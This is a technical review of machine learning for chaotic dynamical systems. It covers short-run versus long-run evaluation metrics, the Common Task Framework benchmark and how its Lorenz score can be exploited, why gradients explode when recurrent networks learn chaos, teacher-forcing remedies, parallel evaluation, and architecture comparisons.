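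Durstewitz and colleagues argue that time-series models should aim to recover the system behind the data, and that tests should check whether they do. They believe that almost every series comes from some dynamical system, and that knowing the system's rule would give the best possible forecasts. A model that approximates the rule can also be started from new states, and might predict an abrupt change of regime. They add that many users care more about the long run. For example, a doctor treating a patient with long Covid wants to know whether a drug helps over time, rather than how the patient will feel on a given day.

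Their evidence comes from eight real-world series, including road traffic, weather, brain recordings and airline passenger numbers. They compared three models designed to recover dynamics (two small recurrent networks and a reservoir computer) with three forecasting methods: AutoARIMA (which selects a linear statistical model automatically), the transformer PatchTST, and NBEATS. Over free runs of 10,000 steps, one of the dynamics models had the best $D_{\text{stsp}}$ on six of the eight series. The forecasting methods' predictions often flattened to a constant or diverged to infinity.

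The dynamics models did less well in the short run, with the lowest MASE on only three series. AutoARIMA, by far the oldest method, had the lowest on four. On the human brain scans, AutoARIMA had the best MASE (2.59, against 4.20 for the reservoir computer) but the worst $D_{\text{stsp}}$ (10.48, against 0.24). Similarly, among the pre-trained models, DynaMix, which Durstewitz's group trained on simulated systems, had the best $D_{\text{stsp}}$ on seven series but the best MASE on only two. Durstewitz and colleagues describe the dynamics models as at least on par with most forecasting models in the short run. That is generous, but the two recurrent networks have only hundreds or thousands of parameters, compared with millions for NBEATS. On a noisy version of the Lorenz system, the errors of the dynamics models also grew more slowly as the noise increased.

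*PhyxMamba* reports a similar split between metrics on simulated and measured chaotic data. On a series recorded from worms, a transformer called CrossFormer had the second-best sMAPE, but its $D_{\text{stsp}}$ was 19.3, nearly double the best model's.

Ordinary forecast error is a good measure when only the next values matter. A grid operator scheduling tomorrow's power stations gains nothing from a model that produces realistic but wrong demand curves. Real series also depend on outside events such as holidays, and knowing about those may help more than knowing the dynamics. Durstewitz and colleagues discuss these objections and accept in principle that some users need only short forecasts. Long-run statistics also make sense only for a system that has settled onto an attractor. The airline series has a rising trend, so it has no attractor to recover, and AutoARIMA was the best of the six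 custom-trained models on both measures for that series.

On the benchmarks with known equations, the long-run measures test whether a model has learned the rule, but not whether it has worked out the current state from partial or noisy observations, because a model can start from the wrong state and still trace the right attractor. An accurate short forecast requires both the rule and the current state.

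### The Common Task Framework

*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* includes both kinds of score in one public test. It criticises weak baselines, selective reporting and inconsistent evaluation in scientific machine learning, and blames self-reporting in particular. A neural network starts from random weights, so its test error varies between training runs, and a researcher can retrain until the error is low. In the framework, a referee therefore scores every entry on the hidden test data. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) cites the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet as a model for this approach.

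The first two systems are the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos spread out in space:

$$u_t + u\,u_x + u_{xx} + \mu\,u_{xxxx} = 0$$

Here $u$ varies along a line as well as in time, and the subscripts denote rates of change. Each system has twelve scores:

| Test | Scores |
|---|---|
| Forecasting from clean data | short run, long run |
| Noisy data, at two noise levels | recovering the clean series, long-run forecast |
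| Limited data, clean and noisy | short run, long run |
| Unseen parameters, between and beyond the training values | short run |

Scores range from −100 to a perfect 100. On the Lorenz system, the short-run score covers the first 20 time steps of 0.05, or about 0.9 Lyapunov times. This score is 100 minus the error as a percentage of the size of the true values. The long-run score compares histograms of each variable over the last 500 steps, using 41 bins. For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the long-run score compares power spectra in space.

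Always predicting the average gives a short-term score of 51.7 on clean Lorenz data. This score divides the error by the size of the values instead of their spread, and $z$ averages about 23.5, so a constant near that level accounts for much of their size. The same prediction gives a long-term score of −91.2, because all its values for each variable fall into a single histogram bin.

Different models did best on the two kinds of score. PyKoopman (89.9) and Spacetime (83.5) had the best long-run scores on clean Lorenz data, but their short-run scores of 34.5 and 19.3 were worse than a constant forecast's. The three best short-run models, a reservoir computer, an LSTM and a network called DeepONet, scored above 99 in the short run but only 45 to 57 in the long run. No method did well on everything, and the highest Lorenz average was the LSTM's 64.5. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky the best average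 was 18.6, and seven of the twelve methods scored below a forecast of all zeros, so the complaint about weak baselines seems justified.

The long-run score on Lorenz is noisy. If the 500 values were independent draws spread evenly over the bins, each bin would hold about 12 of them, and two runs of the same system would score only about 70 against each other. In the 2026 competition on the Lorenz data, for example, *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark* fitted the parameters of the Lorenz equations so closely that the one-step error was 0.01. Using the fitted equations for a whole forecast lowered the entry's average over the twelve scores from 79.52 to 77.42, which implies a drop of roughly 25 points in one long-run score. Using them for only the first 20 steps raised the average to 79.58.

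The long-run score does not depend on the order of the values and is computed separately for each variable. In *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge*, Lu (2026) therefore simulated the Lorenz system, took 500 evenly spaced quantiles of each variable, shuffled them, and submitted them as the last 500 steps. These values do not form a trajectory, but they raised the public score from 82.81 to 83.62. The entry also used a classical smoothing filter, which removed noise better than Lu's transformer. Its final score was 83.86, compared with 61.00 for Lu's reservoir baseline.

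Both entries fitted the Lorenz equations directly, so their total scores are weak evidence of how well a sequence model can learn the system from data. Their settings were also chosen by submitting variants and watching the public score. Hiding the test data prevents researchers from picking the best of many private runs, but repeated submissions allow some of the same selection. A score on the joint distribution of all three variables, or on pairs of successive states, would have detected the shuffled values.

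## Why is chaos hard for recurrent networks to learn?

Training a recurrent network on chaotic data can break down because the gradient becomes too large. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes, and training uses it to adjust the weights. In a network that reproduces chaos, the gradient grows exponentially with the length of the training sequence. Forecast errors grow for the same reason, so no network design can prevent this growth and still produce chaos. The remedies that work change how the network is trained.

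### How the gradient grows

The logistic map shows the problem in its smallest form. Treat it as a recurrent network with one hidden number, $x$, and one weight, $r$, and suppose that training must find $r$ from the value of $x$ after $n$ steps. Let $g_n$ be the rate at which $x_n$ changes with $r$. Then

$$g_{n+1} = x_n(1-x_n) + r(1-2x_n)\,g_n$$

The first term is the direct effect of $r$ at the current step. The second is its accumulated effect from all earlier steps, multiplied by the slope of the curve. Starting from $x_0 = 0.3$ at $r = 4$, the first five values of $g$ are 0.21, −0.44, 0.38, −1.50 and −5.70. Each step doubles a small change on average, so after 50 steps the magnitude of $g$ is around $10^{15}$.

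Since $x$ stays between 0 and 1, a slope that steep can continue only while $r$ changes by about $10^{-15}$, which is close to the smallest change that double-precision arithmetic can represent near 4. A graph of the error against $r$ is therefore a dense row of spikes, and the slope at one point doesn't show where the right value of $r$ lies.

A larger network updates a hidden state by a rule $z_t = F_\theta(z_{t-1})$ with weights $\theta$. Its Jacobian $J_t$ is a matrix that lists how much each number in the new state changes when each number in the old state changes slightly. The standard training method, backpropagation through time, follows a weight's influence from every step $k$ at which it acts to the step $t$ at which the error $L_t$ arises:

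$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_t}\,\big(J_t J_{t-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\big)\,\frac{\partial^+ z_k}{\partial\theta}$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the weight at step $k$. The product of Jacobians also gives the growth of a small difference between two copies of the network, and its long-run growth rate is the network's own largest Lyapunov exponent:

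$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\ln\|P_n\|}{n}, \qquad P_n = J_n\cdots J_2 J_1$$

A network that reproduces the Lorenz system in a free run must separate nearby states as fast as the Lorenz system does, so the network's $\lambda$ is positive. The product then grows roughly as $e^{\lambda(t-k)}$, and the oldest terms in the sum become much larger than the recent ones.

How quickly this becomes a problem depends on how many Lyapunov times the training sequence covers. The table gives the average growth for a network that has learned each system exactly, using the same exponents and steps as before.

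| System | Step | Growth over 200 steps | Growth over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackey–Glass | 1 | 3 | 400 |
| Lorenz | 0.01 | 6 | 8,500 |
| Duffing | 0.11 | 50 | $3\times10^{8}$ |
| Lorenz | 0.05 | 8,500 | $5\times10^{19}$ |
| Logistic map, $r=4$ | 1 | $10^{60}$ | $10^{301}$ |

### The gradient theorem

In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved a formal version of this argument for plain RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear RNNs, whose update is linear within each region of the state space. The theorem applies when the network has a chaotic attractor, meaning that its orbits do not settle into a cycle and have at least one positive Lyapunov exponent. For almost every starting state that leads to the attractor, the derivative of a late state with respect to a much earlier one grows exponentially with the number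 of time steps between them, and the gradient of the error diverges as the sequence length goes to infinity.

The first half of the proof follows from the definition of the exponent. If $\lambda$ is positive, the norm of the Jacobian product must go to infinity along an orbit on the attractor. Oseledets' theorem, a standard result about such products, extends this to almost every starting state, because these states all have the same largest exponent. For the second half, if the norm of the product goes to infinity, at least one of its entries does too, and a weight that acts through that entry has a diverging gradient.

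Two companion theorems cover motion that isn't chaotic. If a network converges to a stable fixed point or a stable cycle, its gradient stays bounded, but the influence of early states fades exponentially. The network then has trouble learning from the distant past, the problem that LSTM and GRU gates address. If the motion is quasi-periodic, circling forever without exactly repeating, the product of Jacobians may grow or shrink, but more slowly than any exponential. Sampling the undriven Van der Pol oscillator at a fixed interval usually produces quasi-periodic motion, because the samples rarely land on the same points of the loop twice. A network learning it therefore avoids the exploding gradients that the Lorenz system causes.

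Some designs prevent exploding gradients by restricting the recurrent weights, but this can also rule out chaos. Mikhaeil and colleagues show this for the unitary RNN, whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of every vector. Its activation function never stretches a vector either, so the norm of the Jacobian product never exceeds 1 and the largest Lyapunov exponent cannot be positive. An LSTM can be chaotic, but its gradients then explode despite its protected memory, because the theorem applies to its hidden state and memory cell together.

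The theorem concerns the recurrence that the gradient passes through. In ordinary teacher forcing, the true values are fixed inputs, so the relevant Jacobian measures only how the old hidden state affects the new one. A network can contract under those inputs during training and still be chaotic when it runs on its own outputs, which makes some remedies possible.

### Resetting the state at intervals

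The most common remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set size. Clipping prevents enormous weight changes, but the oldest time steps still contribute far more to the gradient than recent ones. Truncation cuts the sequence into windows and stops the gradient at their edges. This limits the gradient's growth, but the network may start each window in the wrong state.

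Mikhaeil and colleagues also correct the state. Their method, sparsely forced backpropagation, works as follows:

1. Estimate the system's largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ from the data, and set the interval to $\tau = \ln 2/(\lambda\,\Delta t)$ steps, where $\Delta t$ is the sampling step. This is the time in which a small error doubles, or 0.69 Lyapunov times.
2. Start the network in a state that matches the first observation and let it run on its own for $\tau$ steps, comparing every output with the true value.
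3. After counting the error at the last of these steps, replace the hidden state with one that reproduces the true observation. The output is a matrix $B$ times the hidden state, so inverting $B$, at least approximately, gives the replacement.
4. Repeat to the end of the sequence, then compute the gradient. The replacement comes from the data and not from the network's earlier state, so no gradient passes through it.

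At test time the network runs freely from its starting state. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained a plain RNN, a piecewise-linear RNN and an LSTM this way on the Lorenz system and the driven Duffing oscillator. Their Lorenz parameters ($\sigma = 16$, $\rho = 45.92$, $\beta = 4$) make the system more chaotic than the usual ones do, with a Lyapunov exponent of 1.5, so the formula gives an interval of 46 steps of 0.01. For Duffing it gives about 40 steps of 0.17.

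They judged the networks by long-run behavior, using $D_{\text{stsp}}$ and the Hellinger distance between spectra. All three networks did best at intervals close to the formula's. An LSTM reproduced the Lorenz attractor well with an interval of 30 steps, and badly with 5 or 200. The formula gives 46 steps, so it is a rough guide. Clipping gave much worse results for all three networks, and trying other clipping thresholds on the Lorenz system did not remove the difference.

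Mikhaeil and colleagues also tested whether short windows are enough without correcting the state. They trained an LSTM on 30-step Lorenz windows, starting each window either from zero or from the network's own last state. Both versions failed, so correcting the state matters as well as shortening the windows. The rate of gradient growth also supports this conclusion, because over one doubling time the gradient of a well-trained network only doubles, which is far short of an explosion.

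The method needs intervals short enough to limit the gradient's growth but long enough for the gradient to capture slow behavior. It also needs an estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, which is easy to get for the Lorenz equations but hard from short or noisy measurements.

### Mixing in the true state at every step

Generalized teacher forcing corrects the state a little at each step. Kenji Doya and colleagues proposed the mixing rule in 1992, and Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, worked out what it does to gradients. Before each update, the method replaces the network's state $z_t$ with a weighted average of that state and a state $\bar z_t$ inferred from the data:

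$$\tilde z_t = (1-\alpha)\,z_t + \alpha\,\bar z_t$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the network runs on its own, and with $\alpha = 1$ it starts every step from the data. In between, every Jacobian in the gradient shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$:

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)^{t-k}\,\tilde J_t\,\tilde J_{t-1}\cdots\tilde J_{k+1}$$

Here $\tilde J$ is the Jacobian at the mixed state. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest factor by which any of the network's Jacobians can stretch a vector. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is at least 1, setting $\alpha = 1 - 1/\sigma_{\max}$ keeps the product bounded for sequences of any length. For example, if no Jacobian stretches a vector more than 1.25 times, $\alpha = 0.2$ is enough, because $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. The gradient can still fade, and it fades faster when $\alpha$ is larger than necessary.

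The exact $\sigma_{\max}$ is usually impractical to compute, and safe upper limits on it give weights that are far too large. For a network trained on the Lorenz system, one such limit implies a weight of 0.79, while the best value in a search was about 0.15. Hess and colleagues therefore also adjust the weight during training, which doesn't require a Lyapunov exponent. They start at 1, estimate the average growth from the Jacobians at data-derived states every five updates, and let the weight decay slowly towards the value that would cancel that growth. If that value rises above the current weight, they raise the weight immediately.

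Even 0.15 is much more than is needed to keep the gradient of a trained model from exploding. At their step of 0.01, a network that has learned the standard Lorenz system stretches small differences by about 0.9% per step, so a weight of 0.009 would cancel the average growth. With 0.15, the influence of a state 30 steps back falls to about 1%. The forcing must therefore help in other ways too. It keeps the network near the data while its weights are still wrong, and Hess and colleagues show that a larger $\alpha$ makes the error a smoother function of the weights.

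They trained on 100,000 noisy steps of the Lorenz system, split into sequences of 200 steps, and repeated each training run 20 times. They did the same with Lorenz-96, using 20 coupled variables. The table gives the median $D_{\text{stsp}}$ and the mean squared error 20 steps ahead, with each variable scaled to a variance of 1.

| Method | Lorenz, $D_{\text{stsp}}$ | Lorenz, 20-step error | Lorenz-96, $D_{\text{stsp}}$ | Lorenz-96, 20-step error |
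|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear RNN with generalized forcing | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| Reservoir computer | 0.52 | 0.005 | 2.40 | 0.49 |
| LSTM with truncated gradients | 0.46 | 0.0011 | 5 | 1.14 |

The truncated LSTM did reasonably well on the three-variable Lorenz system, so ordinary training doesn't always fail on chaos. Hess and colleagues call these results a ceiling effect, since nearly every recent method does well on that system. On Lorenz-96 the LSTM did worse than always predicting the mean, which would give an error of about 1, even though it had more than twice as many weights as the forced network.

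On a brain recording, generalized forcing also gave much better long-run behavior than interval forcing, with a $D_{\text{stsp}}$ of 2.1 against 14, but interval forcing had the lower 20-step error, 0.25 against 0.55. The comparison is somewhat unfair to interval forcing because Hess and colleagues took the interval from the formula and observed that other intervals could improve the results.

Forcing is simplest when the observation determines the whole hidden state, as in their Lorenz network, which has three hidden numbers for three observed variables. If the network receives only $x$, many hidden states fit each observation, and replacing the whole hidden state can erase the network's estimates of $y$ and $z$. Generalized forcing brought smaller gains in a larger network where the observations left part of the state undetermined.

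### Training only the output

A reservoir computer avoids the problem by never computing a gradient through time, since its recurrent weights $A$ and input weights $W$ stay fixed. Training collects the hidden states as the columns of a matrix $R$ and the target values in a matrix $U$. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, then gives the output matrix:

$$W_{\text{out}} = U R^{\mathsf T}\,(R R^{\mathsf T} + \beta I)^{-1}$$

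Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A network trained with a fixed recurrence can still produce chaos in a free run, because feeding its output back as input changes the recurrence. Let $A$, $W$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ be the recurrent, input and output weights, $a$ the leakage rate, and $D$ the diagonal matrix of slopes of the tanh function at the current state. With the true series as input, the Jacobian is $(1-a)I + aDA$. In a free run, it is $(1-a)I + aD(A + W W_{\text{out}})$. The network can therefore forget its starting state when driven by the true series and still have a positive Lyapunov exponent in a free run.

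The regression fits the next value without any test of whether the closed loop is stable, as the looping Lorenz reservoir of Pathak and colleagues showed. Jalan and colleagues list sensitivity to settings, such as the scale of the random matrix, as a main weakness, and good settings are often hard to find. A reservoir also needs many units because they are not trained for the task. Hess and colleagues used 201 for the Lorenz system.

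### Computing a recurrence in parallel

The same Jacobian product determines whether a computer can run a recurrence faster than one step at a time. Each state depends on the one before, so computing $T$ states normally takes $T$ steps. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes DEER, a method that works on all the states at once. DEER starts with a guess for the entire trajectory and measures how far each state is from the value the recurrence gives when applied to the previous state. It then replaces the recurrence with a linear approximation around the guess, solves that for a better trajectory, and repeats.

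Linear recurrences can be computed in parallel because matrix products can be grouped in any order. A computer can multiply neighboring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds for $T$ steps, or 15 rounds for 30,000 steps. Each correction of the trajectory therefore takes little time, and the total time depends on how many corrections the method needs.

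If the largest exponent is negative, Gonzalez and colleagues show that about $\log T$ corrections are enough, under conditions that limit temporary growth. The total time is then proportional to $(\log T)^2$. If the exponent is positive, the method meets a badly conditioned problem. Suppose the first state is wrong by a tiny amount and every later state follows the rule exactly. The only mismatch is the tiny one at the start, yet the trajectory ends up far from the true one, so the mismatch gives the method almost nothing to correct. Gonzalez and colleagues measure the conditioning by a number $\mu$, and their bound on it can be rearranged as

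$$b\,e^{\lambda(T-1)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu}} \;\le\; a\left(1 + e^{\lambda} + e^{2\lambda} + \dots + e^{\lambda(T-1)}\right)$$

When $1/\sqrt\mu$ is large, a trajectory can be badly wrong even though its mismatches are small. The constants $a \ge 1$ and $b \le 1$ limit how far the Jacobian product can deviate from its average growth. If $\lambda$ is negative, the sum on the right stays below $1/(1-e^{\lambda})$ however long the sequence is. If $\lambda$ is positive, the left side grows exponentially with $T$.

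In an experiment with 30,000 time steps of 0.01, the parallel method needed 30,000 corrections on the Lorenz system, so it had no advantage over computing the steps in order. Gonzalez and colleagues then ran it on an observer of the Lorenz system, a second system that reconstructs the full state from partial measurements. The observer's exponent was −6.28, and the method needed only three corrections.

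The average exponent doesn't explain every correction count. The Rössler system needed 29,288 corrections, even though its listed exponent is 0.01 per time unit, a rate at which a small difference would grow only twentyfold over the run. Temporary growth, which enters the bound through $a$, may explain part of this. The listed exponent is also well below the 0.071 that other studies give.

According to Gonzalez (2026), *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, the method always reaches the answer in at most $T$ corrections. Some chaotic systems also have a formula that gives any step directly. For the logistic map at $r = 4$, it is $x_n = \sin^2(2^n\pi m_0/2)$, where $m_0$ is the starting value in the doubling form of the map, but using it requires knowing $m_0$ to about $n$ binary digits.

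The argument above concerns evaluating a recurrence whose rule is known. It matters for learning because training must recompute the network's states each time the weights change. It doesn't show that a network with a negative Lyapunov exponent learns better, or that a chaotic one can't learn.

### Long training sequences with forcing

Generalized forcing makes the recurrence stable during training, which also makes parallel evaluation practical. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Hess, Götz and Durstewitz, 2026) combines the two in GTF-DEER, which applies DEER to the forced recurrence, whose Jacobians are smaller. After training, the network runs without forcing and may be chaotic. GTF-DEER was up to 870 times faster than step-by-step training, and its reconstructions were as good or better.

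The speed allowed sequences of nearly 100,000 steps. Longer sequences improved long-run statistics significantly when the data contained slow time scales. For networks with more hidden numbers than observed variables, GTF-DEER forces only the part of the state that the observation determines:

$$\tilde z_t = (I - \alpha B^{+}B)\,z_t + \alpha B^{+}x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation and $B^{+}$ the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix. The rest of the state passes through unchanged, which may be how the network retains slow information. The strict guarantee against exploding gradients no longer holds in this case, though the damping still worked in the experiments.

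They also examined state-space models, which avoid the explosion by a different route. During training, the model's hidden state follows a linear recurrence driven by the true data:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + U x_{t-1} + h, \qquad \hat x_t = B\,\phi(V z_t + b)$$

The Jacobian is $A$ at every step, so chaos in the data cannot make the product explode. When the model runs freely, its prediction $\hat x$ takes the place of $x$, and the recurrence becomes

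$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + U B\,\phi(V z_{t-1} + b) + h$$

This recurrence is nonlinear and can be chaotic. If $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, the recurrence has the same form as a piecewise-linear RNN, except that the matrix $UB$ has limited rank. With three observed variables, the nonlinear term can push the hidden state in at most three directions. Training also never exposes the model to its own errors. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz find that these limits often prevent the model from learning accurate nonlinear dynamics, and that the equivalent linear model could not match GTF-DEER's gains from long sequences.

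### When an LSTM diverges and Mamba does not

Stable training is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned chaos. This matters for comparisons such as *State-space models are accurate and efficient neural operators for dynamical systems* (Hu, Ahmadi Daryakenari and colleagues, 2024), which compares Mamba with eleven other models, including an LSTM and a GRU, on tests that include the chaotic Lorenz system. Its first benchmarks used small models of about 10,000 weights, trained with the Adam optimizer at an initial learning rate of 0.001. The LSTM and GRU learned a driven pendulum without trouble.

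In the setup that Hu and colleagues describe for a system without an outside force, the model receives the starting state as its input at every step and must output the whole trajectory without seeing any later true values. An LSTM or GRU that does this by imitating the system has to generate the chaos in its own hidden state, so the gradient theorem applies in full, and training can diverge as the network approaches chaotic behavior. Mamba avoids this failure because its recurrence is linear in the hidden state once the input is given, and in the usual design every component of the old state shrinks at each step.

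Because of the same property, Mamba's hidden state relaxes towards a fixed value when the input is constant. Mamba can therefore fit a stretch of the Lorenz trajectory as a long transient, but it cannot sustain chaotic motion indefinitely. If the LSTM and GRU diverge on such a task while Mamba trains smoothly, the result shows that Mamba is easier to optimize, but not which model could represent the Lorenz system better.

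Clipping would probably stop the divergence, because it caps the size of each weight change, but Mikhaeil and colleagues' experiments suggest it would not by itself give the LSTM the right attractor. Forcing has a better chance. It resets the LSTM's state to match the true series every few dozen steps during training, and the model can still be tested from the starting state alone. Their LSTM learned the Lorenz attractor this way. They used different Lorenz settings and scored long-run behavior, so their success does not guarantee an accurate trajectory on Hu and colleagues' task. A fair comparison would give the recurrent networks this training before ranking them against Mamba.

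## Which kinds of model do best?

No family of models has won every controlled comparison on chaotic systems. Recurrent networks with added attention did best in one, Mamba in another, reservoir computers in a third, and NBEATS, which has no recurrence or attention, in a fourth. The tasks differed considerably between studies. Some studies hid most of the system from the models or added noise, and the training data ranged from about 900 time steps to two million. A few findings recur across several studies, but most of the rankings hold only for the set-up that produced them.

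### Forecasting with most of the system hidden

Heidenreich and colleagues used a version of Lorenz-96 with three scales of motion. Eight slow variables sit on a ring. Each is coupled to eight faster ones, and each of those to eight that are faster still, which makes 584 variables in all. At their settings the slow variables follow

$$\frac{dX_k}{dt} = F - X_k - \sum_{j=1}^{8} Y_{j,k} + (X_{k+1} - X_{k-2})\,X_{k-1}$$

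where $F$ is an outside forcing and the sum is the effect of the faster variables $Y$ attached to $X_k$. The models saw only the eight slow variables, without noise, so they had to infer that sum from the past. They trained on 200,000 steps of 0.005 time units and then ran freely from 100 starting states. The forcing was 10 in one experiment and 20 in a more chaotic one, with Lyapunov exponents of 2.2 and 4.5.

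Heidenreich and colleagues recombined parts of the architectures to find out which ones matter. They added attention to three recurrent networks: the LSTM, the GRU and the recurrent highway network (RHN), which passes its hidden state through several gated layers at every time step. They also varied the gates and gave some transformers a recurrent memory. For each design they searched a grid of settings and kept the model that did best on validation data. The table gives the valid prediction times as printed, including those for a second system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, for which the models were given the whole state.

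| Model | Lorenz-96, $F=10$ | Lorenz-96, $F=20$ | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.12 | 48 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.64 | 0.17 | 203 |
| GRU | 0.44 | 0.11 | 40 |
| GRU with attention | 0.59 | 0.16 | 264 |
| RHN | 0.51 | 0.15 | 44 |
| RHN with attention | 0.65 | 0.19 | 294 |
| RHN with attention and tuned gates | 0.73 | 0.17 | 314 |
| Transformer, normalising after each block | 0.60 | 0.13 | 223 |
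| Transformer, normalising before each block | 0.56 | 0.11 | 194 |
| The same with tuned gates | 0.66 | 0.15 | 208 |

Among the plain models, the transformers did better than the recurrent networks at the milder forcing. Attention improved every recurrent network and reversed the order, with the best RHN beating the best transformer by about a tenth. At the stronger forcing, every value is below 0.2 and the plain models are hard to tell apart.

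Adding recurrence to the transformers, in the form of a small memory matrix carried from one chunk of the sequence to the next, did not help. It lowered the first transformer's score from 0.60 to 0.54. The second scored 0.57 with the memory, compared with 0.66 with tuned gates alone. Heidenreich and colleagues say they could not find settings that worked and dropped the idea, so the result is evidence against this design more than against recurrence in transformers generally.

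The printed values are probably not in Lyapunov times. No forecast can last 314 Lyapunov times, because even a double-precision rounding error, about $10^{-16}$, grows past the threshold of 0.5 after about 36. If Heidenreich and colleagues used their misprinted formula, which divides by the Lyapunov exponent instead of multiplying by it, the 314 printed for the best Kuramoto–Sivashinsky forecast corresponds to 28 time units, or 2.5 Lyapunov times. Likewise, 0.73 at the milder forcing would be 3.5 Lyapunov times, and 0.19 at the stronger forcing would be 3.8. Stronger forcing would then not have shortened the forecasts in Lyapunov times, although the printed values fall by three quarters. The conversion doesn't change the ranking within each column.

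On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the plain transformers' forecasts stayed accurate more than four times as long as those of the plain recurrent networks. Part of that gap may come from a difference in training. According to the listed settings, the transformers learned from their last eight predictions in each 16-step window, and the recurrent networks from only the last one. Despite this difference, the GRU and RHN with attention outperformed the transformers.

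A design's best score also doesn't show how often it fails. Many of the recurrent networks that Heidenreich and colleagues trained on this equation had a valid prediction time of zero, while even the worst transformer that normalises first scored over 100. Transformers also trained faster. On Lorenz-96, the winning RHN design took almost six times as long to train as that transformer. For someone who can do only a few training runs, the transformer may be the better choice, even though its best score was lower.

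### Estimating the present state from noisy readings

In *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, Liu, Walker and Jain (2026) trained six neural networks on a filtering task, which was to estimate a system's current state from noisy readings. The simulator supplied the true state as the training target. Each network had about 100,000 parameters and trained on 20,000 sequences of 100 steps. The test sequences were 500 steps long. To reduce the effect of chance, Liu and colleagues trained each architecture 15 times, with five random starts on each of three datasets.

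The networks were compared with classical filters, which are given the system's equations, how the readings arise from the state, and how large the noise is. The best of these on Lorenz-96 was the unscented Kalman filter, which adapts the Kalman filter to nonlinear systems. At each step it picks a small set of points around the estimate, one pair for each direction of uncertainty, and runs them through the true equations. The average of the results is the new estimate, and their spread is the new uncertainty. It then corrects the estimate with the latest reading, as the ordinary Kalman filter does. The extended Kalman filter also handles nonlinear systems, but it uses a linear approximation of the equations around a single point.

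| Method | Typical error on Lorenz-96 | Error as a share of the system's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 0.048 | 1.3% |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.049 | 1.4% |
| Mamba and Mamba-2 | 0.052 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-style transformer | 0.099 | 2.8% |
| LSTM | 0.119 | 3.4% |
| GRU | 0.127 | 3.6% |
| Filterformer, a transformer designed for filtering | 0.732 | 20% |

Mamba came within a tenth of a filter that had the equations, even though it learned from data alone. The two transformers differ by a factor of seven, much more than the better one differs from the LSTM, so transformers can't be ranked as a group.

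Liu and colleagues attribute Mamba's lead to its structure. A filter carries a summary of the past from step to step and adds new information to it, and Mamba does this by default. An LSTM also carries a summary, but they argue that it combines the two operations in one nonlinear function, which makes them harder to learn separately. The explanation is plausible, and they describe it as an interpretation rather than a proof. However, the right update for Lorenz-96 is nonlinear, since the filter has to apply the equations' quadratic terms to its estimate. Mamba's update is linear in its hidden state, so in that respect it is no closer to the ideal filter than an LSTM's.

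Dropout may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The GRU, the LSTM and both transformers used it, which means that a random tenth of each network's signals was switched off during training to keep it from memorising the data. The listed settings for Mamba and Mamba-2 include no dropout. Memorising was unlikely with two million training steps for 100,000 parameters, and dropout can make it harder for a network to get within 2% of a target. Rerunning the losing models without dropout would show how much of Mamba's lead remains.

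Mamba-2's lead over the GRU also shrank with less data. Across the study's five systems, Mamba-2's median error relative to the spread was 0.175 with 20 training steps per parameter, compared with 0.224 for the GRU. With one step per parameter, the errors were 0.292 and 0.307.

Testing on sequences five times longer than the training sequences made little difference on Lorenz-96. For almost every model, the error in the last quarter of the test was within 10% of the error in the first quarter, because new observations keep correcting the estimate. But on a chain of linked pendulums, the LSTM's error grew fourfold and Mamba-2's grew by about a third. Mamba's main reported figure for the pendulums excludes the 5% of trajectories on which it failed badly.

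### Small models on the Lorenz system and on memory tasks

In CogScale, Bendi-Ouis and colleagues compared seven architectures at budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 trained parameters. The architectures include xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM with a larger memory, and the reservoir computer, which they ran only at the two smaller budgets. In the Lorenz task, the models see all three variables without noise. In the harder setting, they train on 900 steps of a 2,000-step series and predict the state 15 steps ahead.

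The scores below are averages over ten random starts at the harder setting with 10,000 parameters. The two forecasting columns show mean squared error, and the others show the fraction of wrong answers. In the repetition task, the second half of a sequence copies the first, and the model must detect the repetition and predict the next symbol.

| Model | Lorenz forecast | Sine-wave forecast | Copying | Repetition | Recall by key |
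|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir computer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70% | 64% | 78% |
| Mamba | 0.00 | 0.03 | 50% | 31% | 93% |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.03 | 72% | 58% | 93% |
| xLSTM | 0.01 | 0.04 | 69% | 39% | 91% |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 87% | 87% | 93% |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Transformer, decoder only | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 86% |

The transformers are last on both forecasting tasks but perfect on copying and repetition. The LSTM forecasts well, but its 87% error rate on copying is no better than guessing among eight symbols. On recall by key, almost every model at this size does little better than guessing among 16 symbols, which gives a 94% error rate.

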